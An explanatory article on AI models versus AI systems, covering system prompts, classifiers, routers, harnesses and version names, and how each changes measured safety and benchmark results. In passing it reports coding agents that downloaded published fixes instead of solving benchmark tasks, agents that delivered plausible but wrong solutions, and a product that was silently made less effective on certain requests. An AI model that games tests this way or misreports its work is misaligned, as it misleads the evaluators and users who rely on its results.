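# AI models and AI systems as units of versioning and safety assessment

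## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system?

An AI model is a trained neural network together with the code that runs it. An AI system is the whole product around the model: the instructions it receives, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the rules for choosing which model responds. Anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude is using a system, but the name on the screen is usually a model's, and people who speak of testing "the AI" may mean either. The distinction matters because a company can change the answers without changing the model, by changing other parts of the system.

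### One request, step by step

Suppose a parent opens the phone app for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on 30 October 2026, selects the model Claude Opus 5 and types, "My two-year-old has a fever and weighs 12 kilos. How much children's ibuprofen can I give her?"

Three parties can affect what happens next. The developer, Anthropic, trained the model. The operator, which runs the app, is also Anthropic here, but other companies build their own apps on Claude through its API, the interface that programs use to call a model. The user controls a few settings. The phone app is one surface, or place where people reach the AI. Other surfaces are the website, the programming tool Claude Code and the API.

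The app first puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or operator, before the parent's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps add one to every conversation, and the company updates it from time to time. These updates do not apply to the API, where operators write their own prompts. An Indonesian page of the company's documentation, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists versions for this model dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October version has a detailed rule about medicine for children, which the July version lacks. Under this rule, Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if the parent gives neither. If web search is available, Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. Otherwise, it should give no number from memory and should refer the parent to the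 label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A parent who asked in July used a model of the same name without these instructions.

The app may add more text at this point, such as the user's stated preferences and notes from earlier chats. This part also changes. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation.

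A classifier, a smaller automated check, then flags or blocks certain requests or answers. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks, dangerous biology and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. A question about ibuprofen should pass. If the parent had selected the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 and accidentally triggered the biology check, the app would have used a fallback, handing the request to another model after a classifier stopped the first. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for hacking techniques. The checks also cover files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

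The developer controls the classifiers. Fable users can only choose whether a blocked request switches models or pauses the conversation, and on the API a blocked request switches models only if the operator has set up a fallback. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, and the update was to follow on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a while, the same model ran with different classifiers depending on where a customer had bought access.

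In some products, a router now decides which of several models answers. The Claude app mostly leaves that choice to the user, but ChatGPT used a router when GPT-5 came out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand. A router trained this way can change between releases. OpenAI later let administrators of company accounts change the routing by redirecting reasoning requests to a smaller model.

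An AI model consists of weights and the code needed to run them. Weights are the numbers that a neural network learned in training, and they stay the same until somebody trains it again. Software turns the system prompt, memory and question into one long sequence of word fragments. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The "temperature" setting controls how random each pick is, and the "effort" setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

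The parent cannot change the weights, and neither can the operators of most apps. However, some developers let customers train a model further, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are available for download. A snapshot is a fixed, saved state of a model's weights, and its name often includes a date, as in "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". New models still come out quickly. The product lists in the three Opus 5 prompts include Claude Fable 5 in July, Fable 5.1 on 30 October and Fable 5.2 ten days later.

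The October instructions call for the label, so if the model follows them, its first output is a search request in a fixed format. A model cannot search the web by itself. A harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps, runs the search and adds the result to the sequence, and the model then processes the longer text. The operator decides which tools exist, and the parent can switch web search off. Tools change more often than anything else in the product. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record audio uploads, a connection to Apple's mail and calendar, and a version of GPT-6 Pro that can split a task among several agents. The search results also depend on the people who maintain the web pages, and none of the three parties controls those people.

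Finally, the system checks the answer itself. On Anthropic's models, a classifier can stop a response before the first word or partway through, and the company advises developers to discard any partial text. If the response isn't stopped, the parent reads a dose from the label.

### Behavior as a function

The chain can be written as one expression:

*B = f(W, P, C, T, R, S, H)*

*W* stands for the weights, *P* for the system prompt, *C* for the classifiers, *T* for the tools and the harness that runs them, *R* for the routing, including fallbacks, *S* for the settings, and *H* for the conversation, including any files and memories. *B* is the resulting behavior. Because the software picks each fragment partly at random, *B* is a set of probabilities over possible answers and actions, and the same request can get different answers even when nothing in the brackets has changed.

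A configuration is a particular choice of everything in the brackets except *H*, which is what the configuration works on. The system is the whole arrangement.

Holding *W* fixed does not fix *B*, because *B* is also a function of six other things, and the medicine rule shows that these can make a difference. The unchanged name suggests that Anthropic did not change the weights of Opus 5 between July and October. But with search off, the July configuration allows the model to state a dose from memory, and the October configuration forbids it. With search on, the October configuration again calls for a dose, but from the label. Outsiders cannot fully verify the search-on case, since Anthropic publishes only the prompt for some chats with search off. Whether the model obeys has to be tested, but the prompt does have measurable effects. In its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety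 instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt.

Companies sometimes sell more than one product built on the same model. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. In the notation, the two products have the same *W* but different *C*.

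The weights still matter more than the other components because they determine most of what a system can do. No system prompt will get a competent exploit out of a model that cannot program. The other components mostly determine which of the behaviors made possible by the weights occur, though tools can add new ones. A search, for example, can supply a fact that was not in the training data. If a system uses a router or a fallback, *W* has more than one value, and "the model" in a question about safety may refer to two or three models.

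### Where the vocabulary comes from

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic records to see how people use the two terms. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions trace back to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, drew on the textbook for its 2019 definition, which then influenced international standards, American federal guidance and the EU's AI Act.

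The OECD's use of the word "model" changed between 2019 and 2024. In its 2019 text, a model is a representation of the system's surroundings, much as a weather model represents the atmosphere. By 2024, the OECD was describing a model as a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. A chat model fits the later description but hardly fits the earlier one, because it is not obvious what it represents.

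Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition of a model for current neural networks, covering only the trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. A small add-on of trained weights that adjusts a larger network is therefore part of the model, but a system prompt, a temperature setting and a database that the system searches are not.

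Classifiers are harder to place because many are themselves trained networks. The paper treats them inconsistently, allowing in one table that a trained filter may belong to the model and elsewhere treating filters as system components. Under another of its rules, trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job separately. This settles the question reasonably well, because a classifier does its job separately and is therefore a second, smaller model inside the same system. The rule also resolves an ambiguity in the word "router". Some large networks consist of many sub-networks, with an internal mechanism that sends each piece of text to a few of them. That mechanism is part of the model, unlike the product component that chooses between two complete models.

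Engineers also drew this distinction, but with performance in mind. In 2024 Matei Zaharia and colleagues published an essay on "compound AI systems" on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. Databricks, a data company that Zaharia co-founded, describes these as systems that tackle a task by combining several interacting components. The essay is mainly about how to get good results, and a developer can often gain more by adding search, repeated calls to a model or a checking step than by waiting for a better model. This also matters for safety, because added components can make answers worse.

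*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's government-backed AI Safety Institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product built around it. The same weakness can cause different failures depending on the system. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it may invent a refund policy, and if the chatbot can take actions, it may process the wrong refund. The institute therefore advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the real tools, memory, guardrails and filters in place.

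Some developers have also changed the titles of their safety documents, but the title alone is a poor guide to the contents. A model card describes a trained model, its intended uses, test results and limits. A developer publishes a system card with a release to report its safety and capability tests. As Sun and colleagues note, OpenAI switched from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4 and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7, while Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro in a document that also describes safety filters in the product.

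### Identification and assessment

Identification and safety assessment both depend on the terms "model" and "system." Identification means saying exactly what was running when a system gave a certain answer. A safety assessment is a judgment, based on tests and other evidence, of the harm a model or system could cause. One label may not serve both purposes.

Suppose the parent receives a dangerous dose and someone has to find out why. The investigator needs to know which snapshot answered, which system prompt was used, whether search was on and what it returned, which classifiers ran, and whether a fallback took over. A difference in any of these could be the cause, so identification requires a unit that changes whenever a component does. Current products provide part of this information. A response from Anthropic's API includes the name of the model that produced it and marks any handoff,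 but the model's name does not identify the version of the classifiers.

Outsiders know less about the consumer apps. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public record of Anthropic's prompts, asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). According to its reply, unpublished blocks for features and tools come after the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that some chats use unpublished versions of the prompt. Fable 5 briefly posed a harder problem. Anthropic's policy at launch was to make the model less effective, without notifying the user, on requests about building frontier AI models, so users could not tell which requests were affected. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback only after an outcry,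 which Willison recorded.

Safety assessments, by contrast, have to cover many configurations at once, because serious testing takes too much time and money to repeat each time an operator edits a sentence in a prompt. Assessors therefore need some reason to believe that the differences among those configurations do not matter, and what counts as a reason depends on the harm. The July and October versions of the medicine instructions are presumably interchangeable for the risk that someone gets help with a biological weapon, so one assessment could cover both. But they need separate assessments for the risk of overdosing a toddler.

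A unit that works for versioning can be wrong for safety assessment. If every edit required a new assessment, test results would go out of date almost immediately, and Singapore AISI already finds results for whole systems hard to compare across deployments. Treating the weights as the unit lets results carry over between products, but those results are then applied to configurations that nobody has tried. How serious this drawback is depends on how much behavior can change while the weights stay the same.

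## How much can behavior change while the weights stay the same?

How much behavior changes depends on which part of the system changes and what the test measures. In one safety test, Claude Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58% of conversations through the API without a system prompt and in 96% on Anthropic's website with a system prompt. By contrast, replacing the harness around a coding model usually changes its results about as much as rerunning the same test does.

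Two runs of the same configuration give somewhat different results, so a difference between two configurations means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of one configuration. Many published comparisons include no repeated runs.

### System prompts and classifiers

The largest measured effects of a system prompt come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same weights. To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's aims and tactics. A Claude model plays this user while the tested model responds. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the results for two topics, with margins of error in percentage points.

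| Model | Suicide and self-harm: API, no system prompt | Suicide and self-harm: claude.ai | Child safety: API, no system prompt | Child safety: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

The weights are the same across each row. The main difference between the API and claude.ai columns is the system prompt. The API tests had none, while the claude.ai tests of Fable 5 used a near-final version of the launch prompt. Classifiers may also differ, because their configuration varies by surface and Fable 5 ran with its classifiers and fallback active. They probably matter little here, because none of the classifiers Anthropic added for Fable covers self-harm. Mythos 5, which ran through the API without these safeguards,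 also scored 54% (±14) on the self-harm test, close to Fable's 58%, and Anthropic credits the system prompt with the improvement.

The system prompt changes which model looks safer. On the self-harm test, Sonnet 4.6 is 16 points ahead of Fable 5 through the API but 14 points behind it on claude.ai. Judging by these scores, Sonnet is the safer choice for a developer building an app without a system prompt, and Fable is safer for someone choosing a model on claude.ai.

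Some of this could be chance. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the margin for a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For the API scores, this is √(14² + 9²), or about 17 points, so Sonnet's 16-point lead could just about be chance. For claude.ai it is √(6² + 8²), or 10 points, so Fable's 14-point lead probably isn't. The gap between the models shifts by 30 points from the API to claude.ai, with a margin of about 19. So it is uncertain whether Sonnet is better than Fable without a prompt, but fairly clear that the prompt helps Fable more. Sonnet's 8-point gain is within its margin of 12, so it could also be chance.

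Margins this wide also imply small samples, roughly 50 conversations for Fable and 90 for each of the other models. Fable's sample is probably smaller because Anthropic pooled runs with and without reasoning for Opus and Sonnet, while Fable always reasons before it answers. Comparisons between Fable and the other models therefore reflect different settings as well as different weights.

In the child safety test, the claude.ai configuration raised the scores of Fable and Opus to 96% but lowered Sonnet's from 92% to 85%, a 7-point drop that exceeds its margin of 5. Anthropic does not explain the drop. Developers cannot assume that a prompt that improves one model won't make another worse.

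The effects on single requests are much smaller in percentage points. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful requests through the API and 98.51% on claude.ai. Sonnet went from 97.71% to 98.29%. These scores had little room to rise, so the failure rates are more informative. Fable's fell by about half, from 3.1% to 1.5%. But Fable also refused about one in 200 of the requests it should have answered, up from about one in 10,000. It scored perfectly on single requests about child safety both through the API and on claude.ai, so that test could not have revealed the weakness that appeared over longer conversations.

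In the self-harm conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model tended to suggest substitute behaviors for self-harm, which is clinically contested, and to introduce diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic revised the claude.ai system prompt before release to address these faults, and both became less frequent. The prompt did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic is considering changes to training to address that. A system prompt can correct some faults left by training, but not all of them. Since Anthropic wrote the new instructions after seeing the failures, the 96% may overstate how well the prompt works on conversations unlike those in the test.

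Classifiers can have an even larger effect, but only on the topics they cover. In a test of exploit writing against Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 achieved full control in more than half of 41 environments. When the same weights ran with Fable's classifiers on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. If a fallback model then answers, the change in behavior comes partly from different weights.

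### Interface and web search

People outside a company can compare its website with its API, although they can't see every difference between the two. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT visitors, with the corresponding model on OpenAI's API. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions and collected all 4,812 responses within a week. The table gives the share of correct answers.

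| Benchmark | API, search off | Website, search off | API, search on | Website, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search off, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, though only the SafetyBench gap was statistically significant. Search lowered accuracy on both benchmarks for both the website and the API, and the API's SafetyBench score fell below the website's. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have missed the biggest change in the table.

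The study also compares these differences with ordinary variation between runs. On SafetyBench with search off, two API runs gave different answers to 4.3% of questions, and two website runs differed on 8.2%. An API run and a website run differed on 10.3%. Across all conditions, the disagreement rate between interfaces was 1.14 to 1.30 times the larger of the two rates within an interface. The interface affects the answers, but most of the disagreement would have occurred without switching interfaces.

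The text and citations accompanying the answers differed more than the answers themselves. With search off, 39% of the API's responses on SafetyBench contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% on the website. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both interfaces' responses. The 4% figure is hard to interpret because the comparison pools three runs per interface and does not report the overlap between runs on the same interface. A search engine could return different pages each time.

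Encarnación and colleagues also see a safety problem in inconsistent refusals, since a user might get past a safeguard by asking again. Their data can't show whether this happens, because the model declined to answer only six times in the whole study, and the questions were harmless, so those refusals were not safeguards working as intended.

The study also covers only one model, short questions with fixed options, and users without accounts, so it does not show how memory or personal settings affect behavior. OpenAI's name for the API model ends in "latest", which means the company can change what it refers to. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that both interfaces ran exactly the same weights.

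### The harness

A harness determines what an agent reads, which tools it can use and when it stops, so it could make a large difference to the results, and some comparisons suggest that it does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 45.9% of the time on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites differences of 4 to 10 points for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

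*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a benchmark that tests reproducing scientific papers, the specialized harness won 9 of 12. In web navigation, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. Luck is unlikely to explain 11 wins out of 12, but the size of each gap is uncertain because the team could afford only one run of most combinations.

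Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing repeat runs. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how often a task succeeded in one run and failed in another. In the median comparison, this happened for 13% of tasks when the model and harness stayed the same, 13% when only the harness changed, and 26% when only the model changed.

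They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, which can reveal smaller differences. In eight of 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

One of their results shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a difference that would have looked statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

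Some pairings of model and harness were real exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because of how it handles long replies. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 OpenCode attempts, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Testing one model in two harnesses therefore cannot show which harness is better in general.

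Other recent studies mostly agree. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks under three harness settings, and their ranking is the same in all three. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests three models on 642 tasks in three harnesses and finds that the harness mainly affects cost. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in each.

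The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible if mature harnesses have converged. The earlier study compared a specialized harness with a generic one, whereas Liu and Han compared finished products. Poor integration can also exaggerate the gap between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

Harnesses also change over time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) held a model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The paper also examined updates that made the agent worse, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Users often blame the model for such declines, partly because harnesses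 can update automatically.

Agents can behave differently even when their success rates are similar. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the types of failure differed more. In 14 of 100 attempts, agents in the OpenHands harness settled on a plausible but wrong solution. This never happened in 200 attempts with the other two harnesses. Agents in one of them, Goose, tended to stop when stuck. For a user, an agent that admits failure is safer than one that delivers a faulty program as finished, even if their success rates are equal.

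Access to tools can matter even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix instead of working it out. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off internet access. The models were the same, but with internet access the test did not measure their ability to repair software.

### Serving software and default settings

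The *f* in *B = f(W, P, C, T, R, S, H)* stands for the computers and software that combine the parts. The computers and software can malfunction while every part stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The decline at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

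The third fault is the clearest example of unchanged weights producing different output. An error in translating one operation for Google's AI chips could make the serving software miss the fragments with the highest probabilities, so the text could be wrong even when the weights and probabilities were right.

The faults also lasted longer on some platforms than on others. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the main routing fix to 4 September, the fix on Google's cloud service to 16 September and the one on Amazon's to 18 September. For two weeks, a model's quality could depend on where the customer had bought access. Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money at busy times. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), the company said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of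 day or server load.

A second episode, in spring 2026, involved deliberate changes to a product. By 14 April, complaints were common enough for Fortune to cover them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the problems to three changes. None of them affected the API, so developers who called the same models directly did not have these problems.

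In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Users could change the setting themselves, but most had not, so in practice Anthropic had chosen the effort level for them.

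On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled conversation history. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept acting without the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after searching for the cause for more than a week.

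The last change added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool uses and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline and released it on 16 April. It then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. On one of these tests, the instruction had lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

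Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss such problems. The history bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an automated benchmark would not normally pause that long. This helps reconcile the complaints with the finding that complete harnesses perform about equally well. A benchmark average can stay almost the same while the product gets much worse for people who use it in a particular way.

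The effect of reasoning effort is also less predictable than the complaints suggest. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The tests used 2025 models and were mostly single runs, so the result may not hold for current models. Still, developers need to test a new default effort level on the relevant tasks.

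Kapoor and colleagues also describe a less visible source of variation. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could by default send one request to a copy of a model that stores each weight in 4 bits and the next to an 8-bit copy. Rounding weights this way saves memory but makes them less precise, so strictly speaking, the two copies have different weights under the same name. The researchers did not measure how much this affected the results.

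### Strength of the evidence for each layer

The evidence is best for harnesses. Several independent teams have changed the harness while holding the model fixed, and one has used repeated runs as a control. But these teams mainly measured whether agents completed tasks, mostly in coding. None compared how often agents refuse harmful requests or take dangerous actions under different harnesses. Completing a task depends heavily on ability, which comes mostly from the weights. Refusals and tact may be easier to change without changing the weights, as the self-harm results suggest.

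System prompts have large effects on behavior, but the evidence is narrow. It comes mainly from the developer's own tests, which use small samples and compare a whole prompt with no prompt. Users are more likely to experience a change from one version of a prompt to the next, and the main published measurement of such a change is the 3% drop in Claude Code. Outside researchers could add to this evidence because Anthropic publishes the core of its prompts. They could test different versions through the API and repeat each test often enough to separate the effect from chance.

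One careful study of one model covers the interface and web search, but its multiple-choice questions are unlike most real conversations. The evidence on serving software comes from incidents. Their cause is well established, because the problem ended when engineers undid a change, but we can't learn much from them about how often such faults occur or how much they affect safety.

There is hardly any evidence about how memory and personal settings affect behavior, although many users have them switched on. Evidence about combinations of changes is just as scarce. Liu and Han found that turning off reasoning in one Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in the other two harnesses. With only 45 tasks, this difference between harnesses could be chance. If it is real, evaluators cannot measure each layer separately and add up the effects.

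## What does a version name identify today?

At best, a version name identifies one set of weights. It doesn't specify the system prompt, the classifiers, the tools or the software that runs the model. Many names are less exact than that. OpenAI has several times released a new model in ChatGPT under an existing name, and Anthropic offers the same weights under two names.

### Identifiers and what they fix

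Five kinds of identifier are in common use. The table shows what a person can determine about a request from each one alone.

| Identifier | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing name | GPT-5.2 | A family of models | The model, its snapshot and everything around it |
| Snapshot ID | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | The weights | Prompt, classifiers, tools, settings, serving software |
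| Moving alias | opus | A line of models | The release within that line and everything around it |
| Effort setting | high | The level of reasoning requested | The amount of reasoning that results, and all other components |
| Response metadata | service_tier | A few facts about one finished request | Mainly the versions of classifiers and serving software |

A marketing name can cover several models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5.2 as a model family that includes GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking. If someone reports a bad answer from "GPT-5.2", readers can't tell from that name alone which model wrote it.

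Snapshot IDs are much stricter. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind an ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists. Its older IDs end in a date. When Anthropic released new weights under the existing name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, developers could tell the two models apart only by the dates in their IDs.

Anthropic's model IDs have had no date since the 4.6 generation, which began in February 2026, so they are easy to mistake for aliases. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is the ID of one fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names always point to the latest version.

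Anthropic also promises not to change the "configuration" of an existing ID. "Configuration" must have a narrow meaning here, because the same page lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as infrastructure that can change. The router presumably assigns requests to servers, since the ID already determines the model. Anthropic says that infrastructure updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and that they are the most likely cause when developers notice a difference under a stable ID, but developers cannot check this from the ID.

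Aliases are designed to change which snapshot they point to. In 2025 Anthropic typically pointed an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised developers to use full IDs in finished products. An alias can also point to different models on different platforms at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to Claude Code written before Fable 5.2 came out, "opus" points to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's cloud service. A developer who compares the two services using "opus" is therefore comparing different models.

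A user who chooses an exact version can still be moved to another one. When some people picked Fable 5 from Claude Code's menu, the program saved the ID "claude-fable-5" in their settings. A later release of Claude Code replaced that ID with the alias "fable", which by then pointed to Fable 5.1, and displayed "auto-updated" once, at startup. The change applied only to personal settings on Anthropic's own API. Project and organization settings kept the old ID.

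The same string can identify one snapshot in one setting and match several models in another. In an API request, "claude-fable-5" means one snapshot. In a company's list of models that employees may select in Claude Code, it permits both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Claude Code treats the entry as the beginning of a name. An administrator who approved Fable 5 after testing it may also have approved Fable 5.1.

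Effort settings are part of *S*, the settings in the expression *B = f(W, P, C, T, R, S, H)*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", and not every model supports all of them. A label such as "high" does not specify a number of words or seconds, so it can produce different amounts of reasoning on two models. A developer who leaves the setting blank gets the provider's default, which the provider can lower, as Claude Code's users found in March 2026.

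Along with the answer, a response from OpenAI can include the effort level, the service tier that processed the request, and the version of a prompt template that the developer has stored with the company. The template is a rare example of a component other than the weights that has its own version, but that version covers only the developer's prompt.

OpenAI also has a code, system_fingerprint, which it describes as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with". Developers could use it with "seed", a setting that makes repeated answers more alike, to notice backend changes that might make answers less repeatable. The code still exists, but OpenAI has marked both it and "seed" as deprecated, which means that developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI's current example of a response omits system_fingerprint.

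The fingerprint is a code for the backend, which can include the snapshot, the serving software, numerical settings and hardware, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. A new code therefore shows that something changed but not what, so the fingerprint was never a version number for the system. The field can also be empty. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reports that four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo returned one code three times and another code once, and that the dated snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 returned the same two codes. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo probably pointed to that snapshot, which would explain the overlap. But two codes within four requests suggest that OpenAI was running one model on two backends at once, so a new code did not necessarily mean an update.

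How much remains unknown depends on how someone accesses the model. A developer who calls a snapshot through the API knows *W* from the ID and can record *P*, *T* and most of *S* in their own program. The main unknowns are the provider's classifiers, any routing, and the serving software. Someone using a consumer app usually knows only a marketing name and perhaps an effort level.

### Two names for the same weights

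When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it described Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Mythos went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable went to everyone else. Anthropic kept both names for versions 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are still one model, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

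In these names, the number seems to indicate the weights and the word the safeguards. Going from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 changes *W*, while going from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 changes only *C* and what happens after a classifier fires. This scheme is more informative than most, but only to readers who know how it works. Others could easily take Fable and Mythos for separately trained models.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and found a low level. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two products share the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from training, and it fits the self-harm tests, in which the two products had similar scores through the API. It is weaker for topics on which Fable's classifiers pass the request to another model, and it can't be used to predict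 the effect of a system prompt.

A company can also vary the safeguards without creating a second model name. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists three cybersecurity access programs that a request can specify: "standard", "daybreak_blue" and "daybreak_red". If a developer specifies none, the default depends on the model's cybersecurity tier and the access OpenAI has granted to the developer's organization and project. Two companies could therefore send the same prompt to the same model name and presumably meet different limits on hacking requests.

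Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. A researcher in the program and a member of the public can therefore both be using "Claude Opus" with different classifiers. Anyone who repeats a published safety test needs to know which model and what kind of account the testers used.

### The same name with a changed classifier

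The safeguards behind a name can change while the name stays the same. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that decides which biology questions Fable 5 may answer. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request instead, by about 85% across the company's products.

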